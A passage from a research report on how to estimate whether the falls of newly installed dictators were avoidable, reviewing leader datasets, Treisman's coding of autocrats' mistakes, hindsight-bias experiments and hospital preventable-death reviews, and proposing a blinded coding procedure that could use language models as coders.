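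Bokassa had ruled for more than 13 years, so his fall in 1979 was not a failed consolidation. But his successor, Dacko, lost power to a coup on 1 September 1981, less than two years after his return. A study of coup-installed rulers would count Dacko among those who failed within three years if the 1979 event is coded as a coup, but would leave him out if it is coded as a foreign intervention.

Some coup lists contain clues about causes. For each failed attempt, the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* describes the event and discusses what the plotters wanted, which helps its coders decide whether a successful coup would have changed the regime. A historian could start from the same descriptions to study whether the ruler had a better option, which the coders were not trying to establish.

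### Who is missing from the data

Leader-exit datasets often don't count the quickest failures as failures of a ruler. General Roberto Echevarría tried to overthrow the Dominican Republic's Council of State on 16 January 1962, but the coup collapsed within 48 hours and his own men arrested him. Marshall and Marshall count a coup as successful only if the new executive holds effective authority for at least a month, so Echevarría is a failed plotter in their data. A person can also hold great power without being the recognised leader, as Beria did before his arrest in 1953.

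A leader dataset may omit even an undisputed president if his rule was short. Juan Pereda took power in Bolivia on 21 July 1978 and lost it 126 days later, on 24 November. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists both events as coups. Pereda would meet Sudduth and Bell's one-week minimum for time in power, but Zhu's 180-day minimum excludes him.

General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina became president in December 1981 and resigned in June 1982, after losing the Falklands War. Marshall and Marshall list his exit as a resignation after poor performance or loss of authority, so a researcher who counted only coups would miss it. His decision to invade the islands is an obvious candidate for a decisive mistake. If coerced resignations follow such mistakes more often than coups do, leaving out the resignations makes the estimated share of avoidable failures too low.

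The datasets also miss plots that nobody discovered. If the plotters gave up, the ruler survived, so his case isn't a failed consolidation, but researchers still need it to judge how dangerous a mistake was. Suppose ten rulers ignored signs of unrest in the army, two fell in coups, and the plots against the other eight failed unnoticed. A historian who knew only about the two coups would overestimate the danger of ignoring the signs.

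Plots that governments announce are also an unreliable sample, because a ruler can invent one to get rid of rivals. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks an attempt as possibly staged if the ruler is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of arranging it.

Leader lists also record a narrow escape the same way as a quiet year. General Prosper Avril had ruled Haiti for about six months when four officers kidnapped him on 2 April 1989 and drove him to the airport to deport him. His presidential guards rescued him there, and the attempt collapsed after another general refused the rebels' offer of the presidency. With a one-year window, Avril counts as a survivor, though he might have fallen if the other general had accepted.

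Some attempts to remove a ruler never take place because the ruler removes the reason for them or looks too strong to challenge. This can make strategy look less important than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new rulers each face a threat and that good strategy could save 60 of them. If it saves 50, the other 50 fall, and 10 of those falls (20 per cent) were avoidable. If it saves only 20, the other 80 fall, and 40 of those falls (50 per cent) were avoidable. Strategy could have saved 60 rulers in both cases, but the avoidable share leaves out the rulers it did save. A low share might therefore mean that strategy hardly matters, or that most rulers already use it well.

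The denominator also depends on the observation window and on whether one counts rulers or regimes. In Burkina Faso, Saye Zerbo took power in November 1980 and fell in November 1982. His successor, Jean-Baptiste Ouédraogo, fell in August 1983, and Thomas Sankara then ruled until October 1987. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classifies the 1983 coup as a reshuffle and the other coups as changes of regime, so the three rulers count as two regimes.

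| Observation window | Rulers who failed, out of 3 | Regimes that failed, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0 |
| Three years | 2 | 1 |
| Five years | 3 | 2 |

With a one-year window, researchers studying rulers would have to ask whether Ouédraogo could have saved himself, but those studying regimes would have no failure to explain.

Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing cases might matter. In an invented example, a dataset contains 40 failed consolidations, of which historians judge 20, or 50 per cent, to have been avoidable. The dataset's minimum tenure excludes another 10 rulers who fell very quickly. The true share is between 40 per cent (20 out of 50), if none of those 10 falls was avoidable, and 60 per cent (30 out of 50), if all of them were. Even if the historians judged all 40 recorded cases correctly, nobody could narrow that range without studying the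 missing rulers.

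## Coding causes from histories: Treisman's study of autocrats' mistakes

Finding out which options a ruler passed over requires reading what historians, witnesses and sometimes the ruler himself wrote about his fall. Treisman did this for transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2015, to see whether autocrats chose to give up power or lost it by mistake. A study of failed consolidations could copy much of his method, though he used it to answer a different question.

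### How the study works

Political scientists disagree about what counts as a democratisation, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require only a large improvement, such as a rise of six points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, which runs from full autocracy to full democracy. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote. The rest require both.

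Together the definitions produced 316 candidate episodes. Treisman dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform that matched them, as he explains in the *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (Treisman 2020). For example, one dataset coded Chile as becoming a democracy in 1909 because enough men had met the literacy requirement for voting. Another scored Venezuela as freer in 2013, apparently because Nicolás Maduro had less charisma than Hugo Chávez. Each definition covered between 51 and 183 of the remaining 270 episodes.

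For each episode, Treisman wrote a synopsis based on histories, newspapers, diplomatic cables, memoirs and interviews. He has published all the synopses, which total more than 2,300 pages, or eight or nine per episode. He then rated how well the evidence fitted each possible explanation on a five-point scale, from "very probably no" through "maybe/unclear" to "very probably yes". His main figures count only the top two ratings, "probably" and "very probably".

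In five of the explanations, rulers choose democracy deliberately. They might do so to assure the poor of a lasting share of the country's wealth, to persuade citizens to fight a war, to win votes from a rival faction, to reduce patronage, or to end a long conflict that neither side can win. The alternative is that the ruler was trying to keep power and made at least one mistake that helped him lose it. Treisman derives ten types of mistake from an autocrat's three main tasks: controlling the population, holding his allies together and managing relations with other countries.

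Anyone who codes a mistake as probable must also name a better option and explain how it would have helped. That option must not require a different past. In Treisman's example, we can easily imagine Archduke Franz Ferdinand taking another route through Sarajevo on the day he was assassinated in 1914, but to imagine the Austrian and German commanders understanding each other better during the war that followed, we would also have to change their education and cultures. Treisman excluded the roughly 7 per cent of possible mistakes that failed this test.

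He then assigned each episode to one of three paths.

| Path | Did a mistake probably contribute? | Did the ruler fall before any reform? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | No | No |
| Unintended but unavoidable | No | Yes |
| By mistake | Yes | Either |

Treisman puts an episode on the third path if he finds at least one probable mistake, whatever else contributed. He counts an episode as unavoidable if he finds no probable mistake and the ruler fell before any reform, so he never had to show that nothing could have saved the ruler.

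### What Treisman found

A mistake probably contributed to 74 per cent of democratisations, on average across the eight definitions (range 67 to 85). Another 23 per cent were deliberate (14 to 31), and 3 per cent were unintended but unavoidable (1 to 6). In an earlier version from 2017, Treisman put the share involving mistakes at about two thirds.

The episodes most relevant to failed consolidations began with the ruler's overthrow. They make up as much as 49 per cent of the total under some definitions. Treisman reports that a mistake almost always triggered these revolts or made them fatal.

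The other 97 per cent probably includes some rulers who had no way to stay in power. Treisman counts rulers as having democratised deliberately if they reformed under pressure they could not resist and made no clear mistake, because such cases are hard to tell apart from free choices. In about two thirds of the deliberate cases, none of his five theories applies, and the reasons for reform include foreign occupation and international pressure.

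Some of the contributing mistakes may not have been decisive either. Louis-Philippe of France refused even mild reforms before the revolution of 1848, and Moussa Traoré of Mali refused concessions before his fall in 1991. Treisman counts both refusals as mistakes because early compromises would have improved the rulers' odds of survival, but he accepts that both regimes might have fallen anyway.

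The table shows how often each type of mistake probably contributed.

| Type of mistake | Average share of episodes (%) | Range (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26 | 19–30 | King Aleksandar of Serbia made a marriage that his young officers found dishonourable, and they murdered him in 1903 |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22 | 19–27 | Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a plebiscite he was certain of winning, and lost |
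| Repression that strengthens the opposition | 22 | 16–29 | The shooting of several students and a professor set off protests across Bangladesh in 1990 |
| Failure of domestic policy | 18 | 15–23 | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failure of foreign policy | 17 | 14–25 | Idi Amin of Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978 |
| Splitting civilian supporters | 15 | 12–22 | Juan Perón of Argentina picked a fight with the Catholic Church in 1955 |
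| Refusing useful concessions | 13 | 9–15 | Louis-Philippe would not extend the vote |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12 | 10–15 | Some leaders went on holiday while unrest spread |
| Making harmful concessions | 10 | 8–12 | General Abboud of Sudan let students debate freely and was out of office within weeks |
| Choosing someone who will not defend the regime | 8 | 7–12 | Francisco Franco of Spain chose Juan Carlos as his successor |

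These shares add up to far more than 74 per cent because many rulers made several mistakes. Half of the episodes involved at least two, and a tenth involved four or more. Treisman argues that this makes his main result hard to overturn, since a critic could reject one or even two mistakes in many episodes without changing their path. But the mistakes sometimes overlap. The entry for Greece in 1974, for example, lists the order to attack Turkey under two headings.

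### How sure the coder has to be

Treisman also reports results for a stricter threshold, which counts only "very probably" ratings, and a looser one, which adds "maybe/unclear" to the two ratings in the main figures. Across the eight definitions, the share of episodes with at least one mistake ranges from 46 to 65 per cent under the strict threshold and from 69 to 89 per cent under the loose one. The next table gives averages calculated from his figures.

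| | "Very probably" only (%) | "Probably" or better (%) | "Maybe" or better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mistake of any type | 54 | 74 | 77 |
| Alienating the army or security services | 13 | 26 | 36 |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 4 | 12 | 21 |

The first row suggests that mistakes contributed to about half of the episodes even under the strict threshold. It also means that in roughly a quarter of the episodes Treisman attributes to mistakes, he was not very confident about any single mistake. He uses "probably" where the facts fit a mistake but there is often little direct evidence of what the participants were thinking.

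The other two rows matter more for new rulers, whose main threats are soldiers and allies. Their typical mistakes would be alienating the army or missing a plot, which counts as too little surveillance. The strict threshold halves the frequency of alienating the army and cuts that of too little surveillance by about two thirds. An estimate for failed consolidations would probably rely heavily on these two types of mistake, so it could change more with the threshold than Treisman's 74 per cent does.

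### Where judgement enters

Treisman's coding instructions give examples of each type of mistake. Failing to pay the troops counts as alienating the army, unless finding the money would have created even greater dangers. Appointing disliked commanders, tolerating corruption, changing the promotion rules or failing to promote officers regularly also counts if it made a revolt more likely.

A coder can often find out from a good history whether the troops went unpaid. It is much harder to know what would have happened if the ruler had taken the money from somewhere else. Dismissing a disliked commander might have pleased the junior officers but driven his friends into a plot. When a coup did follow, a coder can easily assume that whatever annoyed the army made the coup more likely.

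Failing to foil a plot counts as a mistake unless the security services did "all that could reasonably be expected". This is close to the standard of what the ruler could have found out, but the instructions leave coders to decide how much it is reasonable to expect. A coder who believes that a competent service uncovers most plots will find a mistake behind almost every successful coup, far more than a coder with the same evidence who thinks that careful plotters usually go undetected.

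Treisman cites the fall of Alfredo Stroessner, who ruled Paraguay until 1989, as an example of alienating the army. Stroessner angered his fellow officers by grooming his son Gustavo, whom they distrusted, to succeed him. He then reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops, and they soon overthrew him. A coder who calls the reshuffle a mistake must assume that Stroessner could have taken their troops away without provoking the same coup a little earlier. That may be true, but their revolt doesn't show it.

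Another difficulty is that the list contains opposite mistakes, such as conceding too much or too little, using too much or too little force, and naming an unpopular successor or none at all. Treisman fairly points out that a ruler may make opposite errors at different moments, but with both on the list, almost anything a fallen ruler did could fit one of its categories. The main safeguard is that the coder must describe a better option, which only works if he also asks how that option might have failed.

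Some of the examples already include a bad outcome, as when a ruler calls an avoidable election and does badly, or legalises parties that later defeat him. Experiments on hindsight give reason to doubt that coders can ignore such outcomes when judging the earlier choice.

Warnings given at the time are therefore better evidence than later regrets. Adolphe Thiers, then Louis-Philippe's premier, pleaded with him to enfranchise another 50,000 to 100,000 people, but the king refused because he would lose his majority. Traoré's ministers warned him of unrest, and he accused them of panicking. By contrast, General Kenan Evren of Turkey regretted only later that he had not created a party loyal to the army after his 1980 coup. He may have been right, but his regret doesn't show that anyone could have known it in time.

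Treisman also considers bias in the sources. He expects rulers' memoirs to understate their mistakes, because admitting errors is embarrassing. The people who overthrew a ruler have a motive to exaggerate his mistakes, because a coup is easier to justify if he had blundered. When a ruler fell within months, his opponents may have written much of what survives about him. Treisman discounted evidence that matched a source's likely bias, but this helps only if other evidence exists.

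### Would other researchers reach the same conclusions?

To test his coding, Treisman had a research assistant judge 14 randomly selected episodes, about 5 per cent of the total. The assistant used the same sources but did not see his synopses or results. Treisman and the assistant each attributed 12 of the 14 episodes to mistakes.

The two coders may not have picked the same 12 episodes. The article seems to imply that they did, but the appendix gives an agreement rate of 86 per cent for this category, which means they differed on two episodes. The simplest explanation is that they agreed on only 11 and each found one that the other did not. They may instead have agreed on all 12 and differed on two others, which one coder marked "maybe" and the other "no".

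Even 86 per cent agreement is less impressive when almost all the episodes fall into one category, because two people who each picked 12 of the 14 at random would agree on about 76 per cent of them on average. Treisman uses measures of agreement designed for such lopsided data, which give scores of 0.79 and 0.84 out of 1. But with only 14 episodes, one or two different judgements would change these scores considerably.

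The two coders agreed less about what kind of mistake a ruler had made. Treisman found failures of domestic policy in two episodes, and the assistant found them in seven. They agreed in only half of the episodes on whether rulers had split their civilian supporters, but in 86 per cent on whether rulers had alienated the army. The assistant tended to see more mistakes, which Treisman takes as a sign that his own coding was cautious. It could equally mean that the instructions leave a lot of room for different standards.

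The disagreement about unavoidable cases is the most worrying one for estimating the avoidable share. Treisman put one of the 14 episodes in that category and the assistant put none there, so the check provides no evidence that two people can agree on which cases were unavoidable. A better check would use more episodes and include coders who are historians and doubt that mistakes matter much.

The share of episodes with a contributing mistake also varies with the quality of the records. Treisman graded the sources for each episode, and between 66 and 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the definition, had at least a moderate amount of information and no serious disagreements. The average share with a contributing mistake is 81 per cent in this group, compared with 74 per cent for all episodes, which implies roughly 50 to 60 per cent for the rest.

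Good records may include mistakes that poor records omit, in which case 81 per cent is the better estimate. The difference may also arise because longer records contain more decisions to criticise, including many that made no difference to the outcome. Well-documented episodes may differ in other ways too. The share of episodes with a mistake rises from 59 per cent in the period up to 1926 to 79 per cent from 1963, perhaps because recent rulers left more evidence, made more mistakes, or both.

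The figures for individual types of mistake don't settle whether longer records reveal real mistakes or just lead coders to find more to blame. In the well-documented episodes, alienating the army rises from 26 to 29 per cent, but splitting civilian supporters falls from 15 to 10, and too little repression or surveillance stays at 12. If coders were just finding more to blame, we might expect all three to rise. A direct test would give coders a short account of an episode first and the full file later. If the mistakes they add are real, they should rest mainly on evidence from before the fall. If they rest mainly on later commentary, the coders have probably just found more to blame.

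### Why 74 per cent is not the avoidable share

Treisman studied democratisations, but many failed consolidations lead only to another dictatorship. The falls of Zerbo, Ouédraogo and Sankara in Burkina Faso, for example, are not among his 270 episodes. In his view, conditions in some countries allow only authoritarian rule, so a ruler's mistake there leads at most to a change of leader. His data leave out these changes, which are central to a study of failed consolidations.

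Treisman's data also include mistakes that did not cause the ruler to lose power. Franco kept power until he died, so his rule is not a failed consolidation under any observation window. Treisman still codes him as having made a mistake, because Juan Carlos and the prime minister Adolfo Suárez dismantled the dictatorship afterwards. In some other episodes, members of the elite made the mistake by choosing the wrong leader. When Treisman counts only mistakes in which the leader took part, the average falls from 74 to 71 per cent.

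New rulers may also make mistakes at a different rate from the long-serving autocrats in his data. Treisman expects them to make more because they lack experience, though he adds that overconfidence may grow with time in office. He notes that dictators are most likely to lose power early, which fits his expectation but also Svolik's theory.

Every regime in the study gave way, at least in part. Treisman acknowledges that little can be learned from such a study about why leaders make mistakes, and he makes no general causal claims. In an interview with Gultasli, *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he said that mistakes are everywhere and that many of them don't bring down a regime. For all we know, 74 per cent of the autocrats who survived a crisis had made similar mistakes. Without knowing how often they did, nobody can use his figure to work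 out what share of the failures was caused by mistakes.

Treisman doesn't think the number of mistakes shows that autocrats are fools. They have to balance force against concessions, keep their allies content and detect disloyalty, often with poor information. He finds it more puzzling that some survive for so long. He also defends counting decisions based on poor information as mistakes, because people say "If I'd known X, I wouldn't have made that mistake". People do talk this way, but that leaves open whether the ruler could have found out X, and the study has no separate code for that.

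For this report's question, the largest gap in Treisman's coding is commitment failure among insiders. No code covers a general who attacks because he cannot trust the ruler's promises. A coder would probably file such a coup under alienating the army, splitting the ruling group or failing to foil a plot. One of Treisman's five theories involves a commitment problem, but it concerns the rich promising to share wealth with the poor, and it fits only about 5 per cent of episodes.

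In the earlier example, a ruler is about to gain a new palace guard and cannot offer his general enough to keep the peace. A historian would find that the ruler created a rival force and that the general revolted shortly before the force was ready. "Avoidably alienating the army" would seem to fit. A careful coder might ask whether the ruler could have delayed the guard or guaranteed the general's future, but nothing in the instructions prompts the coder to ask whether the general would have believed a promise.

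The published averages put a rough limit on the effect of such misfiling. At least one mistake occurred in 74 per cent of episodes and at least two in 50 per cent, so about 24 per cent had exactly one. If one mistake in every episode were really a commitment failure, the share with a contributing mistake would fall from 74 to 50 per cent. It could fall further if the same broken bargain had been coded as several mistakes. Misfiling is a greater risk for failed consolidations, because more of those rulers would have fallen to insiders.

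### Codes for a study of failed consolidations

A new study could keep Treisman's synopses, his confidence scale and his rule that a coder must describe a better option. It would also need to record which ruler fell and when, what he could have known, whether there was a commitment problem, and how likely the better option was to have saved him.

The sample entry below shows how a coder would fill in the form. It uses General Galtieri, whose invasion of the Falklands is one of Treisman's examples of a foreign policy mistake. The ratings are provisional, and the survival chances are invented.

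| Code | What the coder asks | Sample entry: Galtieri |
|---|---|---|
| Person and window | Who lost power, and how soon? | He became president of Argentina in December 1981 and resigned in June 1982, so he failed within one year. Another general replaced him, so the military regime outlasted him. |
| Better option | What else could he have done, and was it feasible? | He could have decided not to invade. Very probably feasible. |
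| Knowledge | Did he know of the danger, could he have found out, or could nobody? | He thought a British response "absolutely improbable". Unclear until the coder has checked what warnings he could have obtained beforehand. |
| Kind of mistake | Were his beliefs wrong, or his reasoning? | Probably a mistake of information, because he was wrong about Britain. |
| Commitment failure | Did an ally turn on him because no promise could be believed? | Probably no. The defeat set off violent protests and divided the military. |
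| Bad luck | Did an event that nobody could foresee contribute? | Maybe. The course of a war can depend on accidents. |
| Chance of survival | How likely was he to last the window if he had chosen the better option? | 60 to 90 per cent for one year, and 20 to 60 per cent for three years. |
| Evidence | How good are the sources, and which date from before the fall? | The coder lists each source with its date and its author's likely bias. |

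Galtieri's chance of survival is lower over three years because he had other problems. He invaded partly to distract the public from economic trouble and human rights abuses, and both would have remained without the invasion. The invasion looks like a decisive mistake if the window is one year, but he might well have fallen within three years anyway.

Coders would need to take the most care with the commitment code, because they could apply it as freely as "alienating the army". They would have to answer four questions. Was the balance of power about to shift towards the ruler? Would his ally have lost from that shift? Could anybody have made the ruler keep a promise to compensate the ally? Did the ruler have a feasible way to provide a guarantee or slow the shift? If the first two answers are yes and the last two are no, the coder has good grounds for recording a commitment failure without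 a mistake. If the ruler had a feasible remedy and overlooked it, the coder should record both a commitment failure and a mistake.

The avoidable share is then the average chance of survival under the best feasible option. Suppose three hypothetical fallen rulers all made a contributing mistake, and would have had chances of 75, 20 and 10 per cent under that option. The avoidable share is 35 per cent. If a coder can give only a range for each ruler, averaging the lower ends and upper ends separately gives a range for the share. The coder should also make a separate estimate for each standard of knowledge.

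Researchers could try this first on Treisman's published synopses, with at least two people independently adding the new codes for rulers who fell within five years of taking power. This would show whether coders can agree on commitment failure and chances of survival before anyone spends years writing new synopses. Rulers such as Zerbo and Ouédraogo, who lost power to another autocrat, would still need new synopses.

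## Hindsight in judgements that a failure was avoidable

Anyone who estimates General Galtieri's chances of survival without the Falklands invasion already knows that he invaded, lost the war and resigned. Treisman also knew the outcomes of all 270 of his episodes. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and researchers who tried to count avoidable failures in medicine and war have met the same problem.

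### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the best-known experiments, first published in 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the result, which was different for each group and false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the passage.

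Among English-speaking students, those who read no result gave a British victory an average chance of 34 per cent, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57 per cent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21 per cent among students who read no result and 38 per cent among those who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

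The result also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who believed Britain had won rated this the most important fact, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much less important. A coder may likewise pay little attention to a regiment's late wages until he learns that the regiment mutinied.

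Asking people to ignore the result hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. Hindsight can also distort witnesses' memories of what they expected. In another study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later recalled their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A minister who recalls years later that he saw a coup coming may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

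Fischhoff accepts that some change of judgement after learning an outcome is reasonable, because the outcome can be evidence about the situation. After a coup, for example, we may learn that the garrison was more discontented than anyone thought. A coder should use that fact when judging the ruler's best choice given full knowledge, but not when judging what the ruler could have found out, unless an inquiry at the time would have revealed it.

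Hindsight could raise or lower the share of falls judged avoidable. If a coup looks obvious in retrospect, the ruler seems foolish to have missed it, so coders will find more mistakes. But if it looks inevitable, they will give him little chance of survival whatever he did. A study could therefore report too many contributing mistakes and too few avoidable falls.

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the version closest to a coder's task, in which people try to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues failed in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The bias is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to justify correcting a coded history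 by subtracting ten points.

A related bias affects how people judge the decision itself. In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates judged medical decisions and monetary gambles, knowing how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of whether he had chosen well. They still rated the same decision more favourably when it ended well. The first of these studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias with 692.

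Suppose two rulers each dismiss a popular commander on equally good evidence that he is plotting. One ruler stays in power, while the dismissed commander's friends overthrow the other. A coder with hindsight bias would call only the second dismissal a mistake, and a study of only fallen rulers would never expose the inconsistency.

### Counting deaths that doctors could have prevented

Doctors who review hospital deaths, much like historians coding the falls of rulers, read the record of a case that ended badly and judge whether better decisions would have changed the outcome. Their answers vary widely. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 6 to 27 per cent of all hospital deaths are potentially preventable.

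In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7 per cent of the deaths, and rated 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. But Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good health with optimal care.

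The last figure is so low partly because many of the patients were already very ill. It also corrects for disagreement among the reviewing doctors. In almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the others did not.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed these 111 deaths alongside 191 from England and Wales. They found that only about a quarter of the variation between individual ratings reflected differences between the deaths, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency. A hospital would need to average about 12 independent reviews to judge a single death reliably.

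Their data give very different answers depending on how one counts:

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviews that rated the death probably or definitely preventable | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Deaths in those categories after removing reviewers' inconsistency | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | 17.5 | 12.4 |

The first row is higher than the second because most deaths had a low chance of being preventable, so errors pushed more of them above the 50 per cent line than below it. Suppose, for example, that 100 fallen rulers each had a 30 per cent chance of surviving under a better option. Coders rate 50 of them correctly, 25 of them 25 points too high and 25 of them 25 points too low. Counting every fall rated above 50 per cent as avoidable gives 25 avoidable falls, whereas perfect coding would give none. The expected number of survivors under the better option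 is 30, which matches the average rating of 30 per cent even with the errors.

Averaging the ratings works only if they are real probabilities, which Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt. Doctors can rank cases to some extent, but nobody has shown that one in five patients with a rating of 20 would have lived with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues would rather ask reviewers how good the care was. The answers could help a hospital improve, but they cannot be used to calculate the share of deaths that were avoidable.

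*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, another hospital study, found that reviewers agreed well on whether medical care had harmed a patient but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. The reviewing committee also found more harmful events when it read the same records a second time. Historians would probably agree more easily that a ruler failed to pay his troops than that paying them would have saved him.

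Hayward told Patient Safety Alert (*New report confirms quality problems are extensive*, 2001) that the errors mostly involved difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that many were really differences of opinion. Lucian Leape, who co-wrote an earlier report that estimated far more deaths from error, found the 0.5 per cent figure implausible and suspected that reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to make medicine look safer. He also objected that an error matters even if the patient would soon have died anyway.

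Leape's last point is a good one for hospital safety, but the avoidable share depends on how long a ruler would have lasted, and a ruler who escapes one coup may fall to the next. Suppose 100 rulers fall to coups exactly one year after taking power, and a better choice would have stopped each coup. If a quarter of those still in power then fell each year, 56 would last three years from taking power and 32 would last five. A historian who asked only whether each coup was preventable would count all 100 failures as avoidable, but the avoidable share is 56 per cent with a three-year window and 32 per cent with a five-year one.

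A ruler's risk of losing power after surviving one threat is hard to estimate. A failed coup may give him an excuse to remove his enemies, or it may be a sign that he has many. Coders could start with the average risk for rulers at the same stage, taken from leader-exit datasets, and then adjust it.

### Counting wars that leaders misjudged

In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut tried to measure how often miscalculation leads states to fight, using 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They assumed that states start wars intending to win, and treated a failure to win as evidence of miscalculation or misperception. They did not examine how leaders reached their decisions.

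Judged by how often the side that started the war won, decisions to go to war have become much worse. That side won 73 per cent of the time up to 1900, 43 per cent from 1901 and 33 per cent from 1946. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation and misperception now dominate these decisions.

Their method builds in outcome bias. Suppose a state would gain 100 from winning a war, would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won, and has a 30 per cent chance of victory. War is then worth 10 on average, compared with 0 for peace. If ten states in this position went to war, all ten would have chosen well, but about seven would lose and appear to have miscalculated. The method would also make a reckless state that won by luck appear rational.

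Lindley and Schildkraut respond that there is no reason to expect luck to favour defenders, and that luck cannot explain why the states that start wars win less often than before. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't show what share of the decisions were mistakes. Leaders may have gone to war at worse odds because their alternatives had become worse. Lindley and Schildkraut discuss Anwar Sadat, who may have attacked Israel in 1973 to bring about negotiations over lost territory, without expecting a military victory. They accept that such cases may partly explain the falling win rate, but argue that states generally start wars hoping to win.

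It is also unclear who started many of these wars. Two of the codings of initiators disagree in 22 of the 79 cases, and a strict rule based on the first militarised action makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The initiators' overall win rate ranges from 46 to 62 per cent across the combinations of codings tested, although it falls over time in all of them.

The same method would be useless for failed consolidations. Almost every new ruler wants to stay in power, so almost every fall would count as a miscalculation, whether or not better strategy could have prevented it.

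Historians could instead examine each decision, but Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought that wars and misperceptions were too varied for any definitive conclusion about how one affects the other. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if wars happen because the participants are uncertain, researchers who know no more than the participants cannot use that uncertainty to predict which crises will end in war. By the same reasoning, a coder who sees only what a ruler could have seen should often be unable to tell whether the ruler fell, and can then at most estimate the odds.

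### A coding procedure that hides the ending

In a study of failed consolidations, one team could compile the case files and a second team could code them without knowing how each case ended.

Each file would contain only evidence from before a fixed date. The compilers should use the same cutoffs for every ruler, such as three, six and twelve months after he took power, because coders would soon notice if every file stopped just before a coup. They should also mix rulers who fell with rulers who survived, without telling the coders how many there are of each.

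The compilers know how each case ended, so their choice of documents could reveal the outcome. They would reduce this risk by working through a fixed list of topics, such as army pay, promotions, reports of plots and foreign support, especially if they also recorded the topics on which they found nothing. For many rulers the only good sources are later histories. Compilers could take dated facts from these and leave out the historians' comments. They should also change names and places, then ask coders to guess who the ruler was. Researchers could separately analyse the cases that coders recognised.

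The coders would list the ruler's feasible options and estimate his chance of staying in power through the window under each, before learning which one he chose. Comparing the estimate for the option he took with the one for the best option would show how much a mistake reduced his chance, which a yes-or-no judgement of whether he made one would not.

These estimates may be no more consistent than simple categories, since in the hospital data a scale from 0 to 100 was no more reliable than five verbal ratings. But probabilities can be checked against outcomes, a check the hospital studies lacked. If coders give a large group of rulers a 70 per cent chance of survival under the choices they made, about 70 per cent should have survived. Researchers could then correct for coders who were too optimistic or too pessimistic. They could not check the estimates for options nobody took, so the share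 of failures judged avoidable would still depend partly on the coders' judgement.

The procedure also needs to show coders what a ruler could have found out. Coders could request a limited number of inquiries, such as investigating five of the ruler's forty commanders. The compilers would answer from archives that opened later, but only with what an inquiry at the time could have revealed. Where the archives contain nothing useful, coders would have to give a wider range.

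Several people should code each file independently. If they were as inconsistent as the hospital reviewers, a reliable judgement of one ruler would take about 12 coders, or 2,400 codings for 200 files. An estimate for the whole group needs fewer coders per file, because many errors cancel out across cases. Three coders per file, with 12 for each file in a random sample, might be enough. Researchers should assign the files at random so that one severe coder does not judge all the rulers of a single country.

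After recording these answers, the researchers could reveal what happened and ask the coders to judge the case again. The change in their answers would show roughly how much knowing the outcome affects their judgement, although some of the change may be reasonable learning.

### Language models as coders

Language models could make it affordable to have every file read 12 times. But a model's training data probably include accounts of what happened to many of these rulers, and changing the names in the files may not hide who they are. For example, a general who seized power in Bolivia in July 1978 is easy to identify as Juan Pereda. Telling the model to ignore the known outcome may work no better than telling Fischhoff's students to do so.

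The 12 readings also come from one model, so they are not independent reviews. Averaging them removes some random variation, but a bias from the model's training would affect all 12. Using several models would help less than expected if they were trained on the same histories.

Researchers could test for hindsight by giving a model three versions of the same file, one with no ending, one in which the ruler falls and one in which he survives. Differences between its answers would show how strongly a stated ending influences it. The effect of endings in its training data is harder to detect, but researchers could compare its predictions for well-known rulers with those for obscure rulers whose files are equally detailed. If it predicts the fates of the well-known rulers much more accurately, it is probably drawing on its training.

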